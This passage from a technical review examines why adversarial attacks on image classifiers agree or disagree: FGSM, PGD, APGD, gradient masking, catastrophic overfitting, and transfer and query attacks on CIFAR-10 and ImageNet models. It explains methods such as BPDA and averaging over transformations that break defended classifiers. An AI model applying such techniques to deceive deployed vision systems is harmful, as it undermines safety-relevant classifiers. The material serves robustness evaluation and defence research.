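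| Attack | Standard network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM and 20-step PGD differ by 37.8 points on the standard network and by 4.1 on the fine-tuned one, so a small budget is not enough to make attacks agree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already described the small gap on the fine-tuned network as a direct consequence of the lower curvature of its loss, but they didn't derive how small the gap should be.

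Going from 7 to 20 PGD steps lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on both networks. That is three in five of the images the standard network still classified correctly after 7 steps, but about one in 190 for the fine-tuned network.

They measured curvature with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how the slope for each pixel value changes as every other pixel value changes. They estimated it over small finite steps, because a piecewise linear network has no curvature at a single point. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the amount of curvature in different directions. Averaged over 100 test images, these eigenvalues were much smaller after fine-tuning, and only a few were large on either network.

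The remaining curvature was also more closely aligned with the gradient after fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. Over 1,000 test images, it averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Curvature along the gradient has little effect on how well an optimiser does. If the objective bends only in that direction, moving through the perturbation set changes the gradient's length but not its signs, provided it doesn't shrink to zero, so the same corner stays best even though the objective is not linear. On such a model, βε² overstates how much optimisers' results can differ, which may be one reason the measured gaps are so small.

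*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar flattening on ImageNet. The test mixes two random perturbations of an image in random proportions, then compares the loss at the mixture with the two losses mixed in the same proportions. If the loss is linear, the two values are equal. Over 10,000 validation images, the average squared difference was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ for an adversarially trained model, about a hundredth of the value for a standard model.

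Because the differences are squared, a factor of 100 means the typical departure from linearity differs by a factor of about 10. Random perturbations also barely change the objective, so a model could pass this test even if its objective curves sharply towards the corners where attacks end up.

### A single step is not enough at 8/255

If the objective were almost exactly linear, FGSM would do as well as any other optimiser. On the robust CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. FGSM therefore missed successful attacks on at least 10.3% of the test images. In the previous section's invented example, where β was 100, it could have missed them on at most 0.5%.

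Under the bound, a single sign step fails only on inputs whose best reachable margin lies between 0 and βε². At least a tenth of the images must then lie in that band, and two optimisers could disagree on all of them without violating the bound. This comparison is loose, because the bound applies to margins and these attacks appear to have maximised cross-entropy. PGD and APGD differ by far less than ten points on robust models, so the bound alone can't explain why they agree so closely.

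The missing part of the explanation is probably that multi-step optimisers recompute the gradient as they move, so they can correct signs that were wrong at the start. This requires the gradient to change slowly enough for the optimiser to follow, a weaker condition than near-linearity across the whole set. Mądry and colleagues note that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

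### The Frank-Wolfe distortion test

A Frank-Wolfe attack ends close to a corner of the cube when few of the gradient's signs change between steps, and further inside when many do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used this to compare standard networks with networks adversarially trained on 10-step PGD. They ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on three CIFAR-10 architectures at ε = 8/255 and measured the distortion ratio, which is the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by its length at a corner. The ratio was close to 1 on the robust networks and clearly lower on the standard ones. The largest change to any pixel was close to ε on both kinds of network, so it doesn't distinguish them. PGD can't replace Frank-Wolfe in this test, because with a large enough step it ends at a corner on any network.

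A two-step attack gives a more direct measurement, because its ratio depends only on how many gradient signs differ between the unaltered image and the FGSM corner. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that as few as 10% of the signs change on the more robust networks, which gives a ratio of about 0.95. On networks that had overfitted to single-step attacks, more than 30% changed in every case, which gives a ratio below 0.86.

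Ten per cent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 pixel values, but the signs most likely to change are those of gradient entries close to zero. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the smallest tenth make up less than 1% of the gradient's ℓ1 norm. By a linear estimate, moving the corresponding pixel values to their other limit would add less than 2% to FGSM's gain, compared with about 20% if the same number of typical entries changed sign.

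Another experiment followed one network through 30 epochs of training on FGSM examples. The network's accuracy against 10-step PGD peaked around epoch 15 and collapsed around epoch 23, and the distortion of Frank-Wolfe attacks fell with it. The two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, but its low distortion still revealed the collapse. The architecture, data and budget were the same before and after the collapse, so the set's size can't account for the change.

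The distortion test supports the claim that gradient signs are stable on robust models, though only along the path of one optimiser.

### Does agreement come from training on PGD?

A network trained on PGD examples learns to resist PGD in particular. Perhaps PGD and similar attacks score alike because they all produce the kind of changes the network was trained on.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* contains evidence against this. Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 examples made with different numbers of PGD steps, and estimated γ, the most that the loss departs from its linear approximation within 8/255. They then ran a strong attack that targets each class in turn.

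| PGD steps in training | Rough size of γ | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

All five networks were trained on PGD, but only those trained with four or more steps became close to linear. When γ is near 0.1, a single sign step is guaranteed to come within about 0.2 of the highest cross-entropy in the set, but at γ near 10 the guarantee widens to 20, which is too loose to be useful.

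Qin and colleagues also trained a network to be locally linear, again with only two search steps per image. They used these steps to search for the point where the linear approximation was worst, then penalised that error instead of the loss on an attacked image. The network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.50%, compared with 0% for one trained on two-step PGD.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced curvature directly with a method called CURE, which penalises the change in the gradient over a short step in the FGSM direction and doesn't train on the loss of attacked images. After CURE, a WideResNet-28-10 classified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and 41.1% under both 40 and 100 steps. They had also trained the robust network in their earlier comparison without PGD, using adversarial examples made with DeepFool.

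Four networks from Qin and colleagues let us compare training methods, since all are WideResNet-28-8 with the same smooth activation function. LLR, their own method, penalizes departures from linearity. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness and also uses perturbed images found by gradient steps.

| Training | 20 sign steps | Strong untargeted attack | Each class targeted | Drop from first to second |
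|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% | 2.80 |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% | 1.17 |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% | 1.28 |
| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% | 1.25 |

If exposure to PGD caused the agreement, the network trained on PGD should show the smallest drop, but it shows the largest. The TRADES network shows the smallest, so exposure to gradient attacks doesn't predict the size of the drop. The stronger attack may also use a different objective from the weaker one, so the drops may not be due to the optimiser alone.

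Targeting every class lowers the PGD-trained network's score by another 5.17 points, nearly twice the drop from switching to a stronger untargeted attack. Even on this network, the choice of target matters more than the extra optimisation.

The activation function also affects the gap between the two untargeted attacks. On the larger WideResNet-40-8 with PGD adversarial training, replacing the piecewise linear ReLU with the smooth softplus reduced the gap from 3.98 points to 2.68. The training attack was the same in both cases, so this is further evidence that smoothness matters more than having trained against PGD.

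### What random restarts found

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising. On both standard and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for each image clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

These results suggest another explanation of the agreement, which is that the set may contain many separate peaks with almost equal loss, so an optimiser reaches a similar loss whichever one it climbs. Near-linearity would make the peaks equal, but it can't be the only cause, because the losses of standard networks also clustered, and those networks are far from linear at these budgets. The experiment varied only the starting point, so it doesn't show that a different update rule would reach the same loss.

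The peaks were also far apart. The angles between pairs of them were close to 90°, and the distances were close to 0.82ε√d, the approximate distance expected between two random points in the cube. Two perpendicular perturbations of equal length that are this far apart must each have length of about 0.58ε√d. A perturbation at a corner has length ε√d, so these peaks can't have been near corners.

This result is hard to reconcile with the distortion test, which found perturbations close to corners on robust networks. Mądry and colleagues don't separate standard from robust networks when they describe the distances, so the two results may concern different models. Alternatively, many pixels may have had a gradient of exactly zero, so sign steps would have left them at their random starting values. Either way, it is too simple to say that every optimiser reaches a single best corner.

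Robust accuracy can differ even when losses are tightly clustered. On the robust MNIST network, with the much larger budget of 0.3, accuracy after 40 PGD steps fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20. With 100 steps, it fell from 91.8% to 89.3%. In both cases, a modest rise in the loss changed the prediction on more than 2% of the images.

### Selection by benchmarks

If attacks scored almost the same because of RobustBench's rules against models that defeat gradients, we would expect their scores to differ more on robust networks that never had to meet those rules.

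The networks of Mądry, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Qin and their colleagues all predate RobustBench. Yet the CURE network's score changed by only 0.3 points between 20 and 100 PGD steps. Liu and colleagues also trained their own networks, on which APGD outperformed PGD by less than a point on average. Small gaps are therefore common even among ordinary robust networks that were not subject to the leaderboard's rules.

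A leaderboard also selects models in a less obvious way, by ranking them on accuracy under a strong attack. The networks trained on one or two PGD steps classify about 84% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack, so they would rank last. Their loss is also the most curved. Ranking by robust accuracy therefore fills the top places with models on which optimisers tend to give similar results, even without a rule about gradients.

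Selection probably explains why exceptions are rare on RobustBench, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training with enough steps produces a network with small gaps.

### A shared blind spot

Attacks could also agree because they all miss the same adversarial examples. If every optimiser follows gradients, none will find a narrow region of high loss that no gradient leads to. The estimates of γ don't rule this out, since they come from a gradient search too.

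Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked their CURE network with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points instead of computing gradients directly. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD, so SPSA was the weaker attack. The two attacks also moved the logits by similar amounts on most of the 1,000 images compared, but SPSA found a stronger perturbation on a few. Because SPSA still follows a slope, it could miss some of the same regions as PGD. Square, the random search in AutoAttack, is a more independent check.

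In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues make a stronger case for shared blind spots. They compared APGD with PWCF, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, on 500 ImageNet images. They described each perturbation by the ratio of its ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm, which is low when most of the change is in a few pixels. PWCF's perturbations varied more than APGD's under the same norm and objective. They conclude that a trustworthy score needs solvers that cover as many patterns as possible, and suggest that adversarially trained models may resist only the patterns they saw in training.

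However, they ran this comparison on a standard model so that every attack would succeed. On such a model, the budget is usually far larger than the smallest change that works, which leaves a large region of successful perturbations. Solvers can stop in different parts of this region and still break the image. On a robust model, the images that some attacks break and others miss are those that can barely be broken within the budget. Testing the theory would require running PWCF on robust models and counting the images it breaks that APGD misses.

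Exact verification would settle the question for any network where it is feasible. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches. An exact verifier searches the possible combinations of on and off units, ruling out large groups at once, until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. It doesn't use gradients, so it can't miss an adversarial example for the same reason PGD might. But the number of combinations can double with every added unit, so exact verification isn't feasible for the large networks on RobustBench.

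The next best test is to compare the attacks with a certified lower bound. On the MNIST model described in the first section, Croce and Hein's attacks came within 0.64 percentage points of the certified bound, so together they missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of 10,000 images. They may have missed fewer, because a proof can also fail on an image that has no adversarial example.

That is good evidence against a large blind spot on one model. It doesn't extend to CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, where provable bounds are usually too low to help. Existing tests do less to rule out a shared blind spot than any other rival explanation.

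### Varying the budget

If optimisers get similar results because the set is small, their results should differ more as it grows. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at six budgets. The second and third columns give the percentage of images each attack broke, and the last two are computed from them.

| Budget | PGD | APGD | Gap in points | Gap as a share of images PGD failed to break | Gap as a share of images APGD broke |
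|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53 | 31.81 | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 8/255 | 56.55 | 57.28 | 0.73 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 12/255 | 78.79 | 79.79 | 1.00 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 16/255 | 92.12 | 92.93 | 0.81 | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| 20/255 | 97.78 | 98.27 | 0.49 | 22.1% | 0.5% |
| 24/255 | 99.43 | 99.60 | 0.17 | 29.8% | 0.2% |

The gap grows as the perturbation limit rises to 12/255, then shrinks because few images are left to break. At 24/255, PGD has broken all but 0.57% of the images, so no attack could beat it by more than 0.57 points. The 0.17-point gap there therefore doesn't show that the attacks agree more closely than at 4/255, where the gap is 0.28 points but 68.47% of the images are still unbroken.

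Dividing the gap by the share of images that PGD failed to break removes this ceiling, and the result rises with each increase in budget, from 0.4% to 30%. On CIFAR-100, the same measure rises from 1.3% to 23%.

This measure is also flawed, because the surviving images change with the budget. At 4/255, most of them probably have no adversarial example within the budget. By 24/255 few such images remain, so the images PGD wrongly fails to break make up a larger share of the survivors, even if there are no more of them. As a share of the images that APGD broke, the gap peaks at about 1.3% and falls to 0.2%. That measure misleads in the other direction, because at large budgets most images are so easy to break that any optimiser succeeds.

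A fairer comparison is how much extra budget PGD would need to break as many images as APGD. Interpolating between the rows gives about 0.12/255 at a budget of 8/255, 0.2/255 at 12/255 and a little under 0.4/255 at 16/255. At 20/255 the estimate is between 0.5/255 and 0.8/255, depending on the interpolation method.

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 roughly triples PGD's shortfall. According to the small-set argument, closing an optimality gap of βε² takes about βε²/‖g‖₁ of extra budget, which would quadruple if β and the gradient stayed the same. The measured growth is in the predicted direction and of a plausible size. The shortfall is also small, since PGD needs only about 1.5% more budget at 8/255 and roughly 3% more at 20/255.

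Liu and colleagues designed the SDM attack around a better objective. In the sweep, it breaks 1.51 points more images than APGD at 8/255 but only 0.37 more at 12/255. At 16/255 and above, APGD is ahead by 0.14 to 0.35 points, although Liu and colleagues describe SDM as the strongest attack at every budget. On this network, a better objective helped more than APGD's kind of search at small budgets and slightly less at large ones.

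Three features of the experiment make it hard to attribute these trends to the size of the set alone. In the main tests, APGD had ten random starts and PGD had one long run, and extra starts are likely to help more in a larger set. If PGD also kept its usual step of 2/255 throughout, that step fell from half the budget to a twelfth of it as the budget grew. Finally, the network was trained only on attacks within 8/255, so its training did nothing to flatten the objective beyond that distance, where the objective probably becomes more curved as the set grows. To separate the effects of set size and curvature, an evaluator would have to train a network at each budget and give both optimisers the same number of starts.

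## Small perturbation sets on which attacks still disagree

Attacks can disagree even when the budget is small. On some models, two attacks with the same budget of 8/255 give robust accuracies tens of points apart. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The argument that attacks agree on small sets holds only if the gradient changes slowly across the set, and a model can violate that condition at any budget.

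*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. All nine had been claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model.

### How a model masks its gradients

**Saturated outputs.** With two classes, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. Suppose a model has a margin of −1.2 on some image and an attack at 8/255 can raise it by 1.88, so the image is easy to break. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the predictions and the adversarial examples the same, but the margin becomes −120 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient of cross-entropy is exactly zero and a sign step leaves the image unchanged. This can happen even when the margin is perfectly linear, because cross-entropy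 stays flat until m approaches zero and then climbs about as fast as m does.

**Non-differentiable steps.** Some defences compress or round the image before classifying it. Rounding produces a staircase, whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The gradient is therefore zero between jumps, even if the staircase rises steadily across the perturbation set. Attackers usually respond with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to compute the output but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. A similar substitution succeeded against the larger MeanSparse model on RobustBench.

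If the model transforms each image at random, each gradient is computed for only one draw of the transformation, and the gradient for the next draw may point to a different change to the image. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the objective over many draws. This average can be smooth even when the gradients for individual draws differ.

**Rough objectives.** An objective can also have ripples that are too small to affect the prediction but steep enough to mislead the attacker. Take a single pixel and let

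f(δ) = 5δ + 0.01 sin(2000δ)

The ripple never changes f by more than 0.01, while the linear part changes it by 0.157 between the centre of the set and its edge at 8/255. But the gradient, 5 + 20 cos(2000δ), is negative at about 42% of points, where a sign step goes the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over one full ripple, about 0.8/255 wide, gives 5, which has the correct sign.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds exploding and vanishing gradients, which often come from defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next. If each pass halves the gradient, 30 passes shrink it by a factor of about a billion.

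### Seven defences attacked again

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reran the original evaluations of seven published defences and then repaired the attacks. They also ran APGD with its two usual objectives. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Within each row the budget is the same, 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. (The MNIST set is not small.)

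| Defence | Original attack, rerun | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial example detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

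Each score comes from 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The large ones are far beyond chance.

Defensive distillation trains a network whose outputs saturate, which causes a rounding problem for the cross-entropy loss. The same optimiser, APGD, failed on 99% of images with cross-entropy and on none with the DLR loss, which avoids the problem by working directly on the logits.

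However, DLR did much worse than cross-entropy against the detector and against deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs. Pintor and colleagues found that the rejection model often gives all classes nearly the same score. The denominator of DLR is then close to zero, and the objective saturates too.

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient jumps constantly. The repaired attack averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, with noise whose standard deviation was 8/255, as large as the budget itself. It also ran for longer and returned the best point it found, whereas the original attack had returned its last. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, close to RobustBench's best known score for such a model.

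Two other failures had simpler causes. The original attack on the ensemble defence used only ten PGD steps, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to zero. The attack on the detector took tiny steps because it used the raw gradient without rescaling it. Rescaling the gradient and doubling the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 77% to 1%. The optimiser made a large difference in both cases, but ordinary PGD was enough to fix the attacks.

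Against the JPEG defence, every attack except the repaired one computed its changes on the undefended network, and most of those changes did not survive compression. The repaired attack used BPDA to include the compression step in its calculation.

### What the indicators detect

Pintor and colleagues also propose six automatic checks, each of which looks for one kind of failure in an attack:

| Indicator | When it triggers | What it detects |
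|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Non-differentiable steps, numerical instability |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Randomness, rough objectives |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Errors in the attack's code |
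| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Too few steps, unsuitable step size |
| Transfer failure | The change fools a substitute model but not the real one | An attack that ignores part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | A search that gets stuck |

The second indicator tests the smoothness premise almost directly. If the loss changes by a tenth within a distance of 0.001, it is unlikely to stay linear all the way to a corner of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation set, which is about 1,700 times as far away.

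Pintor and colleagues found silent success, an error that can make a strong search look weak, in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries at the time.

The fourth indicator triggers, for example, if an attack improves its best loss by 1.5 in total and by 0.03 over the last ten steps. Those steps account for 2% of the improvement, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

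The sixth is harder to interpret. With no limit on the change, an adversarial example must exist, since the attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else. But Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on six recent robust models, and it failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models and on all ten for the other. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong for robust accuracy at 8/255. The objective may be smooth inside the perturbation set even if a search without limits gets stuck far outside it, in regions that an attack within the budget never visits.

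Running 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary adversarially trained network, which scored 48%, triggered none of the six indicators. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a failure, because the indicators cover only known ones. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an older list of five warning signs. Some defences that add random noise mask their gradients without showing those signs, although researchers had begun to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence didn't mask its gradients.

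### A masked defence from 2026

The defences above are old, but new ones still mask gradients. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses of the class, with half of the guesses made at random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 PGD steps, compared with 5.00% for the same network with standard training.

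Zou and colleagues then tested their own defence with other attacks, and most of the advantage disappeared. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the new network scored 16.71% and the standard one 15.42%. Under Square, which uses no gradients, they scored 11.96% and 11.60%.

A transfer test gives the clearest evidence of gradient masking. The new network's accuracy was 48.84% when PGD was run on the network itself, but only 8.29% on images made by running PGD on the standard network. The attack that ignored the target's gradients was therefore far more effective than the one that used them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes this reversal as a strong sign of masked gradients, since an attacker with full access to the target should never do worse than one without it.

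Zou and colleagues' gradient measurements fit this explanation. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps was about 0.8 on the standard network and about −0.2 on the new one, so each step on the new network tended to undo part of the last. The new network's gradients were also shorter, but PGD divides each gradient by its length, so that alone wouldn't have shortened the steps.

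PGD had a Euclidean budget of 7.0 in these tests, fourteen times the usual 0.5, so the perturbation set was not small. Zou and colleagues report that the gap between the two networks under PGD persists at budgets as small as 0.25.

They recommend combining the method with adversarial training. The combined network scored 36.27% under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But it still showed the warning sign, scoring 46.91% on PGD images made from its own gradients and only 22.56% on images made from the network with adversarial training alone.

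### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, wanted to replace the costly PGD attack in training with a single FGSM step. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then attacked them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points:

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
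|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unaltered image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. It is the same sudden collapse that the Frank-Wolfe distortion test revealed.

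Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such network through training. Up to epoch 23, FGSM did nearly as well as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have thought the network had become twice as robust.

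They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. It is 1 when the loss is linear within the set. At the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the direction of the gradient at an image was almost unrelated to the directions of the gradients around it.

This probably happens because FGSM training lowers the loss only at the one corner of the set that FGSM picks. A network can achieve this by becoming robust to every perturbation in the set, or by changing its loss surface so that FGSM picks a harmless corner. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise attributes the collapse to gradient masking.

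Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD examples that they had pushed out to corners. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. So Wong and colleagues were wrong that a random start helps because it gives the network more varied examples, including points away from the corners. Training on corners is enough, as the small-set argument suggests, but on these networks finding the right corner takes more than one gradient.

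They argue that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. On average, a random start with a step of 10/255 gives a change about as long as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no randomness gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step of 8/255 gave only 36.35%, even when they stopped training before the collapse.

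A random start also doesn't prevent the collapse, but only moves it to a larger budget. With a random start, networks trained successfully at budgets up to 9/255, but their robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. At 6/255 and below, even plain FGSM training worked about as well as the alternatives. The collapse therefore depends on the budget, but it doesn't always begin at the same one. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255.

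A small change in the network is enough to cause the collapse. It also occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The best evidence that curvature causes the collapse is that adding GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment, kept FGSM training from collapsing at every budget tested, up to 32/255. The penalty made training take about three times as long.

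Other weak training attacks have the same problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it when training with a one-step version of DeepFool, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it with two-step PGD at larger budgets. Research on low-compute adversarial training still addresses the problem. For example, *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline because it is known to fail this way.

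Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't make attacks agree. On these networks, one-step attacks disagree with multi-step ones, but PGD and APGD still agree because APGD can't lower accuracy further once PGD has reduced it to zero.

### Attackers who cannot see the gradient

Many real attackers have no access to the model's gradients. A transfer attack computes a change that fools a substitute model (a surrogate), then tries it on the target. A query attack sends altered images to the target and uses the outputs to improve them. The small-set argument applies little to either attack, even on a perfectly linear model, because neither uses the target's gradients.

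Suppose the target's objective has gradient g, and the attacker moves to the corner that is best for the surrogate. If the two gradients have the same sign on pixels that make up a share a of ‖g‖₁, the target's objective rises by

(2a − 1) · ε‖g‖₁

When a is 0.5, the attacker gains nothing, and when a is 0.55, the gain is a tenth of what FGSM would achieve with the true gradient. A better optimiser improves the attack on the surrogate but may do little to improve it on the target. A query attacker could estimate the true gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but a single estimate for an ImageNet image would take over 150,000 queries.

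Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured how much these attackers lose. They attacked ImageNet models at 4/255 and reported success rates, the percentage of predictions that each attack changed. All the surrogates in this table had standard training:

| Attack | What it relies on | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten transfer attacks | One surrogate | 1.02 to 2.92 | 0.21 to 1.14 |
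| BASES | Several surrogates and queries | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| TREMBA | Several surrogates and queries | 3.56 | 1.25 |
| SignFlip | Queries | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| Square | Queries | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack | Full access | 43.84 | 25.98 |

Even with a small perturbation set, these attacks' success rates differed widely on the robust ResNet-50. Square succeeded more than five times as often as the best of the ten transfer attacks, and AutoAttack succeeded nearly three times as often as Square.

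The ten transfer attacks score within two points of one another, but for a different reason from PGD and APGD. They agree because nearly all of them fail on images that AutoAttack can break. LGV, one of the ten, succeeded on 90.11% of images against a ResNet-50 with standard training and on 2.92% against the robust one.

The choice of surrogate matters much more than the update rule. Three momentum variants of FGSM use the same surrogate, and their success rates on the robust ResNet-50 range only from 1.68% to 1.89%. Replacing the standard surrogate with a robust one raised the success rate of GHOST, another transfer attack, from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, above Square's rate, though one of its new surrogates was a smaller Swin model from the same research group as the target. Across attacks and robust targets, the average gain was about 6.5 percentage points.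 Against a target with standard training, robust surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 points.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) propose a new optimiser for transfer attacks in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. It replaces the sign function with a scaling based on past gradients, and they report better transfer between different architectures. Given how far LGV fell, a gain on standard targets is weak evidence of a gain on robust ones.

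The type of attacker can change which defence looks better. Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust models, and the one that ranked second under AutoAttack combines a robust network with a standard one. Yet seven of the black-box attacks, including BASES and GHOST, broke it more easily than they broke models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because its standard network resembles the surrogates that those attacks use.

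## Larger and differently shaped perturbation sets

Most of the close agreement described so far comes from ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. Under these budgets, each pixel value has its own limit, so the attacker can change them all at once by following the gradient's signs. Other perturbation sets limit the total change across pixel values, or let a few values change a lot. On these sets, the scores of competent gradient-based attacks can differ by ten points or more.

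### Spending an ℓ1 budget

In the two-pixel example, the best ℓ1 change put the whole budget on the pixel with the larger gradient entry. But pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a single value can change by at most 1, while a common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) worked out the step that most increases a linear objective when both the total change and the range of each pixel value are limited. The attacker takes the pixel values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each as far as it can go until the budget for total change runs out. Suppose three values have gradient entries of 5, 4 and 3, each can move by 0.5, and the budget is 1.2. The best change is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which raises the objective by 2.5 + 2 + 0.6 = 5.1.

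If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move by 0.5 on average, so an ℓ1 budget of 12 allows changes to about 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The steepest ℓ1 step ignores the pixel range and changes only one value. PGD with that step would need at least about 24 iterations to reach the best point even on a linear model, compared with four under an ℓ∞ budget with the usual step size. Two ℓ1 attacks can therefore get different scores on a linear model just because one changes more values per step.

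*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced SLIDE, an attack that changes more pixel values at each step. It picks the values with the largest few per cent of gradient entries, skips any already at their limit, and changes the rest by the same amount. With a 1% cut-off, each step changes about 31 values on CIFAR-10. On undefended networks, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than PGD with one-value steps.

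Croce and Hein's ℓ1 version of APGD adjusts how many pixel values each step changes as it runs. It starts with a fifth of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular checkpoints, it resets that number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best point so far. By the end of a run, its steps change about as many values as the linear calculation gives.

### Getting back inside the set

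After each step, the attack has to return to the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, clipping is enough. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, but this wastes part of the budget.

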